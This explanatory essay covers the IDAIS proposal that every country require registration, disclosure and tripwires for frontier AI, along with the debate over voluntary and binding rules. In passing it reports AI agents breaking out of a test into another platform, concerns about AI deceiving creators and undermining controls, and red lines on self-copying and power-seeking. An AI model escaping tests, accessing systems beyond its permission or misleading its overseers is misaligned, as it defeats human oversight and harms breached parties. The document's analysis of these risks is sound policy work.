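# Model registration, disclosure and tripwires as a minimum safety standard for frontier AI

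## What the three measures are and where the proposal came from

Model registration, disclosure and tripwires are three duties that a government can place on the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Registration means reporting a system's existence to an authority. Disclosure means publishing what the company knows about the system's risks, or filing it in confidence. A tripwire is a danger sign named in advance, together with the step that someone must take when it appears. The proposal that every country should require at least these measures came from scientists from China and the West who met in Venice in September 2024. They met as part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings that usually end in a joint statement. The *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (IDAIS, 2024) calls for "a minimal set of effective safety preparedness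 measures, including model registration, disclosure, and tripwires".

Four computer scientists convened the first of these meetings in 2023. Two of them, Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, hold the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. The other two were Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu who now works at Tsinghua. The organisers' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, lists about thirty signatories for Venice. Most were academics, but Sam Bowman worked at the American developer Anthropic and Tang Jie was chief scientist of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. The Safe AI Forum, the non-profit that runs the dialogues, takes no money from corporate AI labs.

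The signatories wrote the text for governments, but it binds no state. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), the organisers' announcement, describes how they spent the first half of the meeting on the text and then presented it to policy experts, including former heads of state.

### What the signatories asked for

Under the Venice plan, each state would first set up an authority able to detect and respond to AI incidents and catastrophic risks on its own territory. An international body would bring these authorities together, help them develop and audit their safety regulations, and ensure that every state adopts the minimal set. Over time, the body could also set standards and use verification methods, which let one party check what another claims. Penalties would come at this later stage, and the one example IDAIS gave is requiring countries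 to comply with global standards before they can sell into other countries' markets. In the long run, the signatories wanted an international regime that would prevent anyone from developing models that pose global catastrophic risks.

The penalties are part of the later verification of more demanding rules, so it is unclear what the body could do about a state that declined to adopt the minimal set.

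The list of measures is open-ended. The statement introduces it with the word "including", and a parallel passage adds incident reporting and contingency plans. Both additions overlap with the three measures. Incident reporting, a duty to tell an authority when something has gone wrong, is a form of disclosure. A contingency plan sets out who does what in an emergency, as does the second half of a tripwire.

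"Minimal" is best read as meaning that every participating state would impose the same few duties but could require more. The word does not specify how strict the duties should be, and the signatories did not define any of the three. A register that listed only company names would fit the wording, as would one that recorded every large training run before it began.

### The vocabulary

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. That definition moves every few months, so lawmakers usually substitute something they can count: *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train the model. The unit is the *FLOP*, or floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of the kind that computers do with decimal numbers. Legal thresholds tend to sit at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. To give a sense of scale, suppose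 that one advanced chip performs 10^15 operations a second. Ten thousand such chips running without a pause would reach 10^25 in about twelve days and 10^26 in just under four months. (FLOP here is a quantity of work. Engineers use a nearly identical abbreviation for the speed of a chip, which causes endless confusion.)

Training produces the model's *weights*, the large collection of numbers that determines how it responds to input. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model, with or without the developer's consent. Some developers publish their weights, and after that no authority can count the copies. This matters for registration, and even more for any rule that requires a developer to switch a model off.

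An *evaluation* is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. A tester might give the model a few hundred computer security problems and record how many it solves, or place it in a staged situation and watch whether it breaks a rule. Evaluations produce much of the information developers have to disclose, and they are the usual way to find out whether a model has reached a tripwire.

With these terms in hand, the three measures are easy to picture.

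*Registration* works like car registration. The owner gives an authority a few prescribed facts so that the authority can find the owner when it needs to. With a register of frontier models, a government would know who is building what and whom to call in an emergency, but the register would not by itself make any model safer. New York has since legislated for a register.

*Disclosure* means that a developer may have to publish an account of a model's risks, tests and safeguards, or file it in confidence. Medicine manufacturers have to do both. They list the known side effects in a leaflet in the box, and they give the regulator a much thicker file that the public doesn't see. The Venice text does not specify which form of disclosure the signatories meant.

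A *tripwire* is a threshold set in advance, together with an action that must follow when it is reached. For example, a town might decide in dry weather to evacuate its lowest streets whenever the river reaches four metres. An AI tripwire might be an evaluation result showing that a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, coupled with a duty to withhold the model until adequate safeguards are in place. Deciding in advance matters because a company with a finished product and a close rival is badly placed to make the decision calmly. The policy writer Holden Karnofsky later worked out tripwires of this kind for particular capabilities.

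The measures depend on one another. An authority cannot ask about a model's evaluations if it does not know the model exists, and it cannot tell whether a developer has passed a tripwire unless somebody discloses the results.

### What lies above the minimum

The minimal set belongs to the first of the Venice statement's three proposals, which covers emergency preparedness. The second, which the signatories called a Safety Assurance Framework, is much more demanding, but the two are easy to confuse.

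Its main tool is the *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Engineers in other safety-critical fields routinely write them. IDAIS wanted developers to submit one before deploying any model whose capabilities exceed a specified threshold, and suggested that states could require independent experts to approve it before the developer trained the model further or released it. The signatories did not want to rely on evaluations alone because tests can signal danger but give too coarse a picture of a model to guarantee its safety.

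The two proposals differ in the burden of proof they place on developers. Under the minimal set, a developer reports and then goes ahead unless a tripwire stops it. The safety-case rule is effectively a licensing requirement, because the developer may not go ahead until it has persuaded someone that doing so is safe.

How convincing a safety case would have to be is less clear, because two versions of the text are in circulation. In one, a safety case is a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, by Nathan Gardels in the magazine Noema, prints a version in which the developer has to demonstrate transparently that the probability of harm is low. The first wording appears to require a calculation, which may be more than anyone can provide for a system whose inner workings are poorly understood. Both versions list the same measures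 of registration, disclosure and tripwires.

The two proposals overlap in one place. The safety-case rule depends on *early-warning thresholds*, levels of capability showing that a model may be close to a *red line*, which is something no AI system should be allowed to do. Limited testing is enough until a model crosses such a threshold, when heavier duties begin. But a capability level that triggers a prescribed duty is a tripwire in the ordinary sense. If a state adopted the minimal set and made "submit a safety case for approval" the response to its tripwires, it would have adopted most of the safety-case proposal as well. The burden of the minimal set therefore depends heavily on what its tripwires require people to do.

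The third proposal is for research, especially into ways to verify what developers and states claim about safety. The signatories hoped that states could one day use audits, software records or mechanisms built into AI chips to check one another's declarations of large training runs.

### From Oxford to London

All three measures predate the Venice list. The first dialogue met at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, in October 2023, shortly before the first international AI Safety Summit. IDAIS (2023) recommended mandatory registration for anyone creating, selling or using a model above a certain capability threshold, including open-source copies and derivatives. This would give governments a view of emerging risks that they lacked. Developers would also have to give the authorities risk assessments and predictions of how their systems would behave in outside tests and after release. Finally, IDAIS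 (2023) recommended red lines that, if crossed, would require the immediate termination of an AI system and all its copies. These red lines are tripwires, though IDAIS (2023) does not use that word.

Even then, the conveners were asking for much more than a minimum. In *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, a press release from CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley, Bengio called on developers to demonstrate that their approach is safe before they train or deploy a system. Russell added that those who cannot do so "cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop." At least some signatories of the Venice minimum therefore see it as a first step and agree with critics who find it too weak.

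The second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, drew the red lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has five:

- no AI system should be capable of copying or improving itself unless people have expressly approved the step and helped with it;
- none should act to increase its own power and influence unduly;
- none should substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction;
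- none should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm;
- none should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about its likelihood or capability of doing any of the above.

Most of these concern a system's abilities, which testers can look for before release. The one on power concerns the system's behavior, which may become apparent only after release, so a tripwire for it would need continuous monitoring.

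The Beijing statement also made the registration proposal more specific. Developers would have to register training runs as well as models, and the threshold could be based on compute instead of capability, so a government could learn of a model while its developer was still making it. The signatories wanted registration to give governments the means to stop a dangerous model from spreading. They also wanted countries to lose access to global markets if an international audit found their rules inadequate.

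The Venice sentence is less detailed than these texts. Its list of three measures sets no threshold, doesn't mention open-source copies or training runs, and requires no audit. The Venice statement added the international body and the idea of a shared minimum standard. A short, vague list is easier for rival governments to accept, which may be why the signatories wrote one, though they gave no such reason.

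Later meetings turned to other subjects. The one in Shanghai in July 2025 was about deception by AI systems. *Special Edition*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, whose chief executive signed the Shanghai statement, lists three calls: safety assurance from frontier developers, verifiable global red lines, and research into systems that are safe by design. The organisers' summary adds an international body to coordinate standards and verification. The red lines, the assurance and the idea of a coordinating body were all carried over from Venice. Neither summary mentions registration or tripwires, but that is weak evidence that the group had given them up, since summaries leave things out. Concordia AI also noted that earlier statements had placed the risks largely in the future, whereas this one described AI systems that were already able and inclined to undermine their creators' controls.

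The fifth dialogue met at the Royal Society in London in April 2026. Tsinghua University's Chinese-language notice *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reports the signatories' warning that, on current trends, non-state groups with little technical skill could use some state-level cyberattack methods within a year. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* lists their priorities, which included protecting critical infrastructure, hardening the safeguards on frontier models and building the capacity to evaluate them. A government without that evaluation capacity could not operate its own tripwire and would have to rely on what the developer told it.

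The dialogues' influence is hard to judge. Gardels, who co-founded the institute that co-hosted the Venice meeting, likened the dialogues to the Pugwash conferences, at which scientists from both sides of the Cold War prepared the ground for nuclear treaties. Gardels also called Venice a "first-ever consensus" on regulating AI as a global public good, but the Oxford statement had used the phrase "global public good" and recommended regulation a year earlier. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, offers somewhat better evidence. It credits unofficial dialogues, including the Oxford and Beijing meetings, with informing later official negotiations, and lists model registration among the practices that such dialogues have discussed. Zhang has said that many governments, including China's, drew on the IDAIS statements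 when they wrote their rules, but Zhang is one of the conveners and named no particular rule.

Opinion on the proposal divides roughly three ways. Some people think every country should adopt a small set of binding rules like this one. Others prefer voluntary commitments by developers and think binding common rules would be premature or harmful. A third group objects that registration and reporting will not stop a catastrophe, and thinks developers should need permission before they build or release the most dangerous systems. Much of the disagreement depends on four questions that evidence can at least narrow. The first is which models the rules would cover, given that compute is only a proxy for danger. The second is whether anyone can trust what a company discloses about itself. The third is whether tripwires work, which requires that they trigger in time and that people under commercial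 pressure then obey them. The fourth is whether rival states would adopt a common minimum and keep to it, and governments' declarations in 2026 offer some evidence on this.

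## The case for a small set of rules that every country adopts

Supporters of a common minimum give reasons why countries need to act together. They also argue that adopting rules that impose little burden now is better than having none, an argument that applies equally to a country acting alone.

### Harm and competition across borders

Someone in one country can use a model trained in a second country to attack a hospital in a third. A state that regulates only its own developers therefore does not protect its people from models developed elsewhere, while foreigners get much of the benefit of its rules. Economists call such a benefit a *public good* because no one can be excluded from it and one person's use leaves no less for others. Countries tend to provide too little of these goods because each would rather rely on others to provide them.

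An example with invented numbers shows how this happens. Two rival states are each considering a safety measure. A state that adopts it loses 1 and gains 0.6, and its rival also gains 0.6. The table gives the net result for one of the states.

| | Its rival adopts | Its rival does not adopt |
|---|---|---|
| The state adopts | 0.6 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.2 | 0.6 − 1 = −0.4 |
| The state does not adopt | 0.6 | 0 |

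The state does better by 0.4 if it doesn't adopt, whatever its rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both end up with 0 when each could have had 0.2. This is a prisoner's dilemma. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law article arguing that states have an international obligation to regulate AI, uses the same term for states' current position. An agreement helps because each state can make its adoption conditional on the other's. Each would still be tempted to cheat, since a state that broke the agreement while its rival kept it would get 0.6 instead of 0.2. Each state therefore needs a way to check that the other is complying.

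With these benefits, the argument works only if the measure costs between 0.6 and 1.2. Above 1.2, both states lose even when both adopt it. Below 0.6, each state gains by adopting it alone, so no agreement is needed. An agreement is also unnecessary if the cost stays at 1 but the adopting state's own benefit rises to 1.1, because that state then gains 0.1 whatever its rival does. Real cases in which states gain by adopting a measure alone may be common. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence, a far more drastic step than a register.

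This is awkward for supporters, who also say that registration and disclosure impose little burden. If so, states have good reason to adopt them without waiting for others, and some have. The European Union and California both legislated without a treaty. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The dilemma applies more to tripwires. A state that makes its developers hold back a finished model may give a rival the lead, so it could lose a lot by acting alone.

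Governments may also compete to have the lightest rules. If officials fear that regulation will slow their own companies or drive them abroad, each country has a reason to undercut the others, and standards fall everywhere. A common minimum standard would limit how far they could fall. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls this pattern the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which governments that see AI as an arms race loosen their rules at home and engage only cautiously abroad, while all professing support for responsible AI. It also raises the question of whether winning such a race would bring significant security gains. If it would not, governments are overestimating what they lose by regulating, and better analysis might change their behaviour as much as a treaty would.

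The effect of a safety floor also depends on who has to meet it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) uses a mathematical model of a regulator, a company that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist firm that adapts it. In one worked example, a safety floor for the builder alone made the final products slightly safer, while a weak floor for the specialist alone made them less safe than they would have been with no regulation. The model is simplified, but its results support placing the duties on frontier developers.

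### What governments cannot see

A government cannot respond to a model it does not know exists, or learn from an accident that nobody reports. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of a test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that the public learned of this and similar incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, AI companies and the companies the agents had breached. Several jurisdictions already had reporting laws, but the news did not come out through them.

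The same incident shows why supporters want shared definitions. California officials said it fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, while OpenAI did notify the authorities in the European Union. If countries define an incident differently, nobody can meaningfully add up their reports, because a rise in the total may only mean that one country has widened its definition. An authority that hears of a dangerous fault also needs to describe it to its counterparts in terms they recognise. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an assessment of how ready countries are to govern frontier AI, finds that incident reporting and cross-border risk notification lag behind other capabilities.

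However, a shared definition improves on the current mix of definitions only if it is broad enough to include incidents like the break-in. If every country had used California's threshold, OpenAI would have had no duty to report that incident to anyone.

### Disclosure as a source of evidence

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) makes the most developed argument for starting with disclosure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a frontier AI bill, in September 2024 and asked three academics to lead a study of what the state should do instead. The resulting report recommends principles and does not endorse any particular bill.

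The case for common rules starts from an "evidence dilemma" described in the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, an expert review led by Bengio. If governments act early, on thin evidence, their rules may prove useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for better evidence, a sudden jump in capabilities may catch them unprepared. Bommasani and colleagues propose to ease the dilemma with rules whose first purpose is to produce evidence. Under this "trust but verify" approach, developers would have to disclose what they know about their models' risks and how they manage them. Outsiders would check those claims, and legislators would use the results to decide whether stronger rules are necessary.

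Developers know more about their models than anyone else, but they have shared little of what they know. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index scored 14 major developers on how much information they make public. The average score was 47% for risks, 31% for safeguards, and only 15% for what happens once people are using the models.

Bommasani and colleagues use historical cases to show what can happen when an industry keeps evidence of harm to itself. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but they paid for public statements stressing the uncertainty. The first American regulation, in 1966, required one mild sentence on each packet. Much of the evidence came out only through lawsuits, which ended in a 1998 settlement that cost the companies an estimated $200 billion or more over 25 years. Oil companies likewise modelled global warming fairly accurately but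 told the public that the science was unsettled. Because companies that control the evidence can mislead people about it, the report adds independent evaluation, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harm after release.

The comparison has limits, and the report does not suggest that AI companies share the tobacco companies' motives. Tobacco companies hid what they knew, but AI developers may not understand the worst risks themselves, and disclosure rules cannot reveal what nobody knows. Bommasani and colleagues accept this and give it as one reason for letting outside researchers test the models.

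Proponents argue that sharing the information would cost companies little because they already produce much of it for their own use. Companies could publish whatever their competitors already know and give commercially sensitive material only to the government. The low cost is plausible, though it has been inferred rather than measured. Proponents also expect that once outsiders can compare safety practices, a company that falls behind will attract scrutiny, which could lead companies to compete on safety in a "race to the top". That would require customers, journalists or regulators to read the documents and act on what they find.

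This gives supporters a reason to start early, even with modest rules, because a state can tighten a disclosure rule later but cannot recover records that nobody kept. The report's example of a missed opportunity is the internet, whose designers built it for a small community that trusted one another. In 1988 a student's program spread out of control and compromised 5–10% of connected machines within a day. The underlying weaknesses persisted and were very hard to remove by the time the internet had become a commercial network.

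Tobacco regulation also shows that a weak first step can prevent stronger ones. The mild federal labelling law blocked American states that wanted to go further. A common minimum avoids this problem only if countries remain free to set stricter rules.

California adopted much of this reasoning in SB 53. The early results are mixed, and the evidence that was supposed to justify the approach is still incomplete. A year after the law passed, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues still call it an experiment that can inform federal policy, but they also say California needs to make sure the government gets enough information on serious incidents.

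### A list short enough to agree on

Rival governments can agree that a developer should report a serious accident even if they disagree about how dangerous AI is or who should lead in it. A full licensing regime would require them to agree on much more, including what counts as safe enough and who decides.

Governments appear to share at least some concerns. Free Press Journal's *Strategic Foresight Group Unveils AI Report* describes a study that the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, launched in Geneva in July 2026. The group found broad agreement among governments on four extreme risks: cyberattacks on critical systems, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and highly autonomous systems that people cannot control. It suggested a training compute of 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP as an international reference point for extra safety measures, and mandatory reports of serious incidents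 within about 72 hours. It also wanted safety testing before release, which goes beyond the Venice minimum. But governments can agree that a risk is serious without committing to anything, so their agreement is weak evidence that they would accept duties.

A short list of shared rules lets countries differ on everything else. The Venice statement, in the version Gardels printed, says that national safety frameworks may vary and calls on states to work towards recognising one another's. Developers would also benefit, because they could prepare much of the same information for every authority.

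### What experts think of the measures

Surveys can show how widely specialists share these views, but not whether a measure reduces harm. In 2024 researchers asked 76 experts, in fields ranging from AI safety to critical infrastructure, which of 27 measures would be effective against large-scale risks from general-purpose AI. They rated incident reporting combined with the sharing of security information highest, with 70% to 91% judging it effective, depending on the type of risk. For external audits before release, the range was 62% to 87%. At least 91% considered each measure technically feasible. Such broad approval gives little guidance on which measures to adopt first, and a technically feasible measure may still be politically infeasible.

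*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports a second survey from autumn 2024, which asked more directly about thresholds and what should follow when a developer passes one. Of the 379 experts invited, 166 responded, rating statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Harmonising thresholds across countries scored 1.14 on average. Telling the government when a model passes a compute threshold scored only 0.65, but telling it when a model crosses a red line scored 1.26. Respondents also agreed (1.13) that nobody yet knows which safeguards would be adequate for a given level of capability. This supports a minimum that begins with reporting, since respondents favoured telling the government about a crossed red line but thought adequate safeguards were still unknown. The survey did not ask whether thresholds were a good idea, and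 Schuett and colleagues warn that the questions may have implied that they were.

A panel run by the research institute RAND was more pessimistic. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports the views of 24 American experts on 11 types of legal and policy measure, collected over three rounds in early 2025. The experts doubted that most of the measures were feasible or desirable, and their doubts about feasibility grew over the rounds. They most favoured incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards. Mandatory audits were among the least promising measures. A measure can work well on paper and still have little chance of becoming law in the United States, so this does not necessarily contradict the 2024 result on audits. But the findings only partly support the Venice minimum, which would require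 disclosure, because the panel preferred to encourage it.

Newer surveys show more alarm, though they cover AI governance in general rather than these three measures. The Council on Foreign Relations surveyed 350 foreign policy experts and reported in July 2026 that almost all of them thought governments were failing to keep pace with AI. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed 111 national security experts between April and July. According to Cybersecurity Dive, one of its main findings was that the US government cannot verify frontier developers' claims. The experts also worried that the government depends so heavily on the industry's expertise that companies could steer their own regulation.

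## The case for voluntary commitments and against binding common rules

Opponents of a binding common minimum disagree about how much government involvement they want. Some reject any mandate on frontier developers. The American vice president leaned this way in September 2026. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president expressed a preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

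Others accept national rules but not international ones. A legislature can repeal its own mistakes, but changing an international agreement takes the consent of the other countries, including rivals who may benefit from the mistake. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, told the United Nations Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected central control of AI by international bodies. National rules have more support. OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework in June 2026, around the time that two members of Congress, one from each party, circulated a draft bill. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines the blueprint.

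A third group would put most effort into making society harder to damage. Its members can support some rules for developers but doubt that those rules will provide most of the protection.

### Objections to any mandate

Legislators who write rules now may regulate the wrong things. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act had no specific duties for general-purpose models, so legislators had to add them during negotiations. In the United States, a House of Representatives task force published AI principles and legislative proposals in December 2024. By September 2026 the Speaker, Mike Johnson, was describing them as "rendered obsolete", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

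Supporters of the minimum reply that reporting duties go out of date more slowly than technical requirements. A law requiring developers to report their tests and results can stay the same while the tests change. This argument is good for registration and disclosure but weaker for tripwires, which have to name particular capabilities. Both sides can also cite the European case, since the draft missed the most important models but legislators corrected it before the law took effect.

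Opponents also fear that registration will grow into licensing. Once developers must file a form before training or releasing a model, an official who can reject the form as incomplete can delay the model, and a later legislature can add conditions. Supporters have given them some reason to worry, because the Venice signatories also wanted safety cases, which states could require experts to approve. A legislature can reduce the risk by treating the duty as met once the form is filed and giving the authority no power to refuse it, but it cannot stop a later legislature from changing those rules.

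The cost of compliance may favour large firms. If lawyers, testers and paperwork cost a hypothetical $2 million a year, that would be 0.01% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion and 20% for one that earns $10 million. Large companies might even welcome rules that burden their smaller competitors more. The usual remedy is to exempt smaller firms. California's SB 53, for example, reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. An exemption protects small firms only while legislators keep the threshold high. Voluntary schemes can also favour incumbents. Six large companies signed the White House accord described below and agreed to meet regularly to set standards that smaller developers may later have to follow.

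Developers who publish their weights cannot see what most users do with the model, stop someone from removing its safeguards, or recall the copies. A duty to monitor use or shut the model down would therefore amount to a ban on open release. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li made this objection to California's SB 1047 in 2024, although legislators had by then limited the bill's shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control. Li later helped to lead the California study that recommended disclosure, so someone can oppose controls on later use and still want developers to tell the public more.

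A December 2024 workshop statement published by the Center for Data Innovation combines the two positions in the same way. It urges governments to avoid restricting research on open-source AI safety, and researchers to concentrate on *marginal risk*, the danger that open access adds to what already exists. But it also calls for consistent incident reporting across countries, which is part of the Venice minimum. The participants were anonymous and did not necessarily endorse every line. Supporters of the minimum can add that an open-weight developer can register a model, test it and publish the results before release, and that these tests matter more if nobody can recall the model afterwards.

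### Rivals and conflicting rules

Opponents of international rules expect rivals to sign an agreement and then ignore it, so a state that complied would hold its own companies back while a rival's companies went ahead. An article in Fortune (2026) describes the same problem but treats it as a reason to seek an agreement. It argues that a company that slows down alone has "simply lost ground", and that no government can credibly restrain its companies unless China and other AI powers make comparable commitments.

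The objection is much stronger against common tripwires than against a common register, because tripwires could make an honest state lose its lead. If a rival keeps a false register, the honest state has spent some money on paperwork but still knows more about its own developers.

Within the United States, opponents complain more about differing rules. A company that has to report one set of incidents to California and another to New York spends money on lawyers without necessarily making anyone safer. President Trump acted on this complaint in a December 2025 executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. He told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones, including those that might force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment.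 He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and states have kept legislating. Trump's order also allowed for the possibility of a common rule. It asked the federal communications regulator to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws.

The complaint about conflicting rules is an argument for one set of rules, which supporters of the minimum also want. The two sides disagree about whether states may add to it. Under the common minimum, each state could require more, so companies might still face many different laws. Only a ceiling, which forbids stricter rules, would remove the differences, and a weak ceiling held back tobacco regulation in American states.

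Trump's statements in November 2026 leave the federal position unclear. He said "I don't mind guardrails", so long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, 2026, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, 2026, *Trump warns against robust regulations*). A light reporting duty might count as either a guardrail or regulation. For now, the administration relies on promises from the companies.

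### The Joint Commitment

The main set of promises is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).) Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. The White House's December statement lists SpaceX in place of xAI; Elon Musk runs both. Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese developers did not sign.

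*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. These layers had no dates until the companies met the White House's AI task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines from that meeting.

| Layer | What each company promised | Deadline |
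|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and use, and prevent them from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems found | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
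| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026, with no date for finishing the work |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the other layers, receive their reports and ensure that the company fixes problems | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The accord goes further than the Venice minimum in some respects, which does not mention outside auditors or company boards. It falls short in others, since none of its four layers requires a company to register a model or publish an auditor's findings. It also contains no tripwire, because the companies promised to fix problems but named no capability or event that would oblige them to stop training or withhold a model.

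The companies choose and pay the auditors and write the standards the auditors will apply. They have a month longer to write the standards than to hire the auditors. IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026) points out that the "critical areas" the internal controls are supposed to monitor are still not fully defined. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that companies remain free to decide the scope and scale of their own oversight.

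Nobody has announced a penalty for breaking the promises. Trump called them "morally binding". LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, describes the December deadlines as "binding" but adds that any consequences of missing them are unknown. Stan reports that the pledges remain voluntary, which is more accurate on the available evidence. A company that misled customers about its compliance might face an ordinary deception case, but the case would punish the false statement, and the company could still withdraw the promise.

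The best argument for the accord is its speed. The companies agreed dates about nine weeks after signing it, while Congress remained at an impasse. They can also revise their standards without waiting for legislation. RAND's panel of American experts was more hopeful about voluntary safety standards than about most mandates. Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Londoño works at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank generally sceptical of regulation.

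Not all the signatories regard the pact as a substitute for law, and its text allows the measures to become laws or regulations later. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the pact only "a start", whereas Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal team would not have solved that problem by itself. An auditor who reports directly to an independent board committee might help, if the committee is willing to overrule the executives.

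In the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), companies voluntarily promised internal and external *red-teaming*, in which testers try to make a model do harm. They intended the promises to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, later scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping eight such promises. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, but the average was 53%, and the average for protecting model weights was only 17%. Some companies may have done more than they published.

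Several critics would therefore put legal force behind self-regulation. *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (Atlantic Council, 2026) argues that the accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight to succeed. An industry body could provide some of that enforcement. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed creating one to test advanced models before deployment. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed the idea and compared the body to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. But that comparison favours a mandate, because American law requires most brokers to join the authority and a government agency supervises it.

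Federal policy may soon change. The White House's AI task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until about mid-February 2027, to advise on how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reports that the task force commissioned a study of AI risks covering cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models.

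### The review framework and the Dumfries House Principles

Before the accord, the White House had worked on a voluntary framework under which the government would evaluate advanced models before public release. The framework was reportedly close to final in July 2026, but Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, wrote that it was still unclear how the review would work, which models it would cover, and whether it was truly voluntary.

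In August, reports suggested that the White House would not publish the framework. The Cato Institute's *Cato's Londoño* (2026) quotes Londoño's objections. An evaluation scheme is meant to reassure people that a model is safe, but this one was reportedly open only to invited companies, and the public would see neither the tests nor the results. Londoño asked how anyone would know that a model had no serious faults or that people could control it, and whether a company that made a false safety claim but still got government approval would remain liable for the harm. There is no publicly known penalty for refusing a review or ignoring its result.

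The fear that registers turn into licences applies to voluntary review too. A company that depends on the government's goodwill may find it hard to decline an invitation to a review, and an unpublished review can become a condition of release without a vote in the legislature. A statute that required registration but expressly withheld the power to refuse it would give developers more protection.

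The Dumfries House Principles, which developers signed in Britain in December 2026, are much more general. King Charles III had invited companies and others to a meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland two months earlier, and the Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit that organises conferences, drafted the text. The signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft. The ten principles commit them to AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design" and under human control, and to protecting the environment. LaCasse reports that it is unclear whether the principles bind anyone, and mentions neither a body to check compliance nor a penalty for breaking them.

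### Making society harder to damage

*Resilience* is the ability to withstand and recover from harm, whatever the cause. A hospital with good offline backups can recover from a cyberattack whether the attacker used a registered model, a foreign one or none at all. The approach is attractive because it does not depend on identifying the dangerous model in advance or on getting rivals to cooperate.

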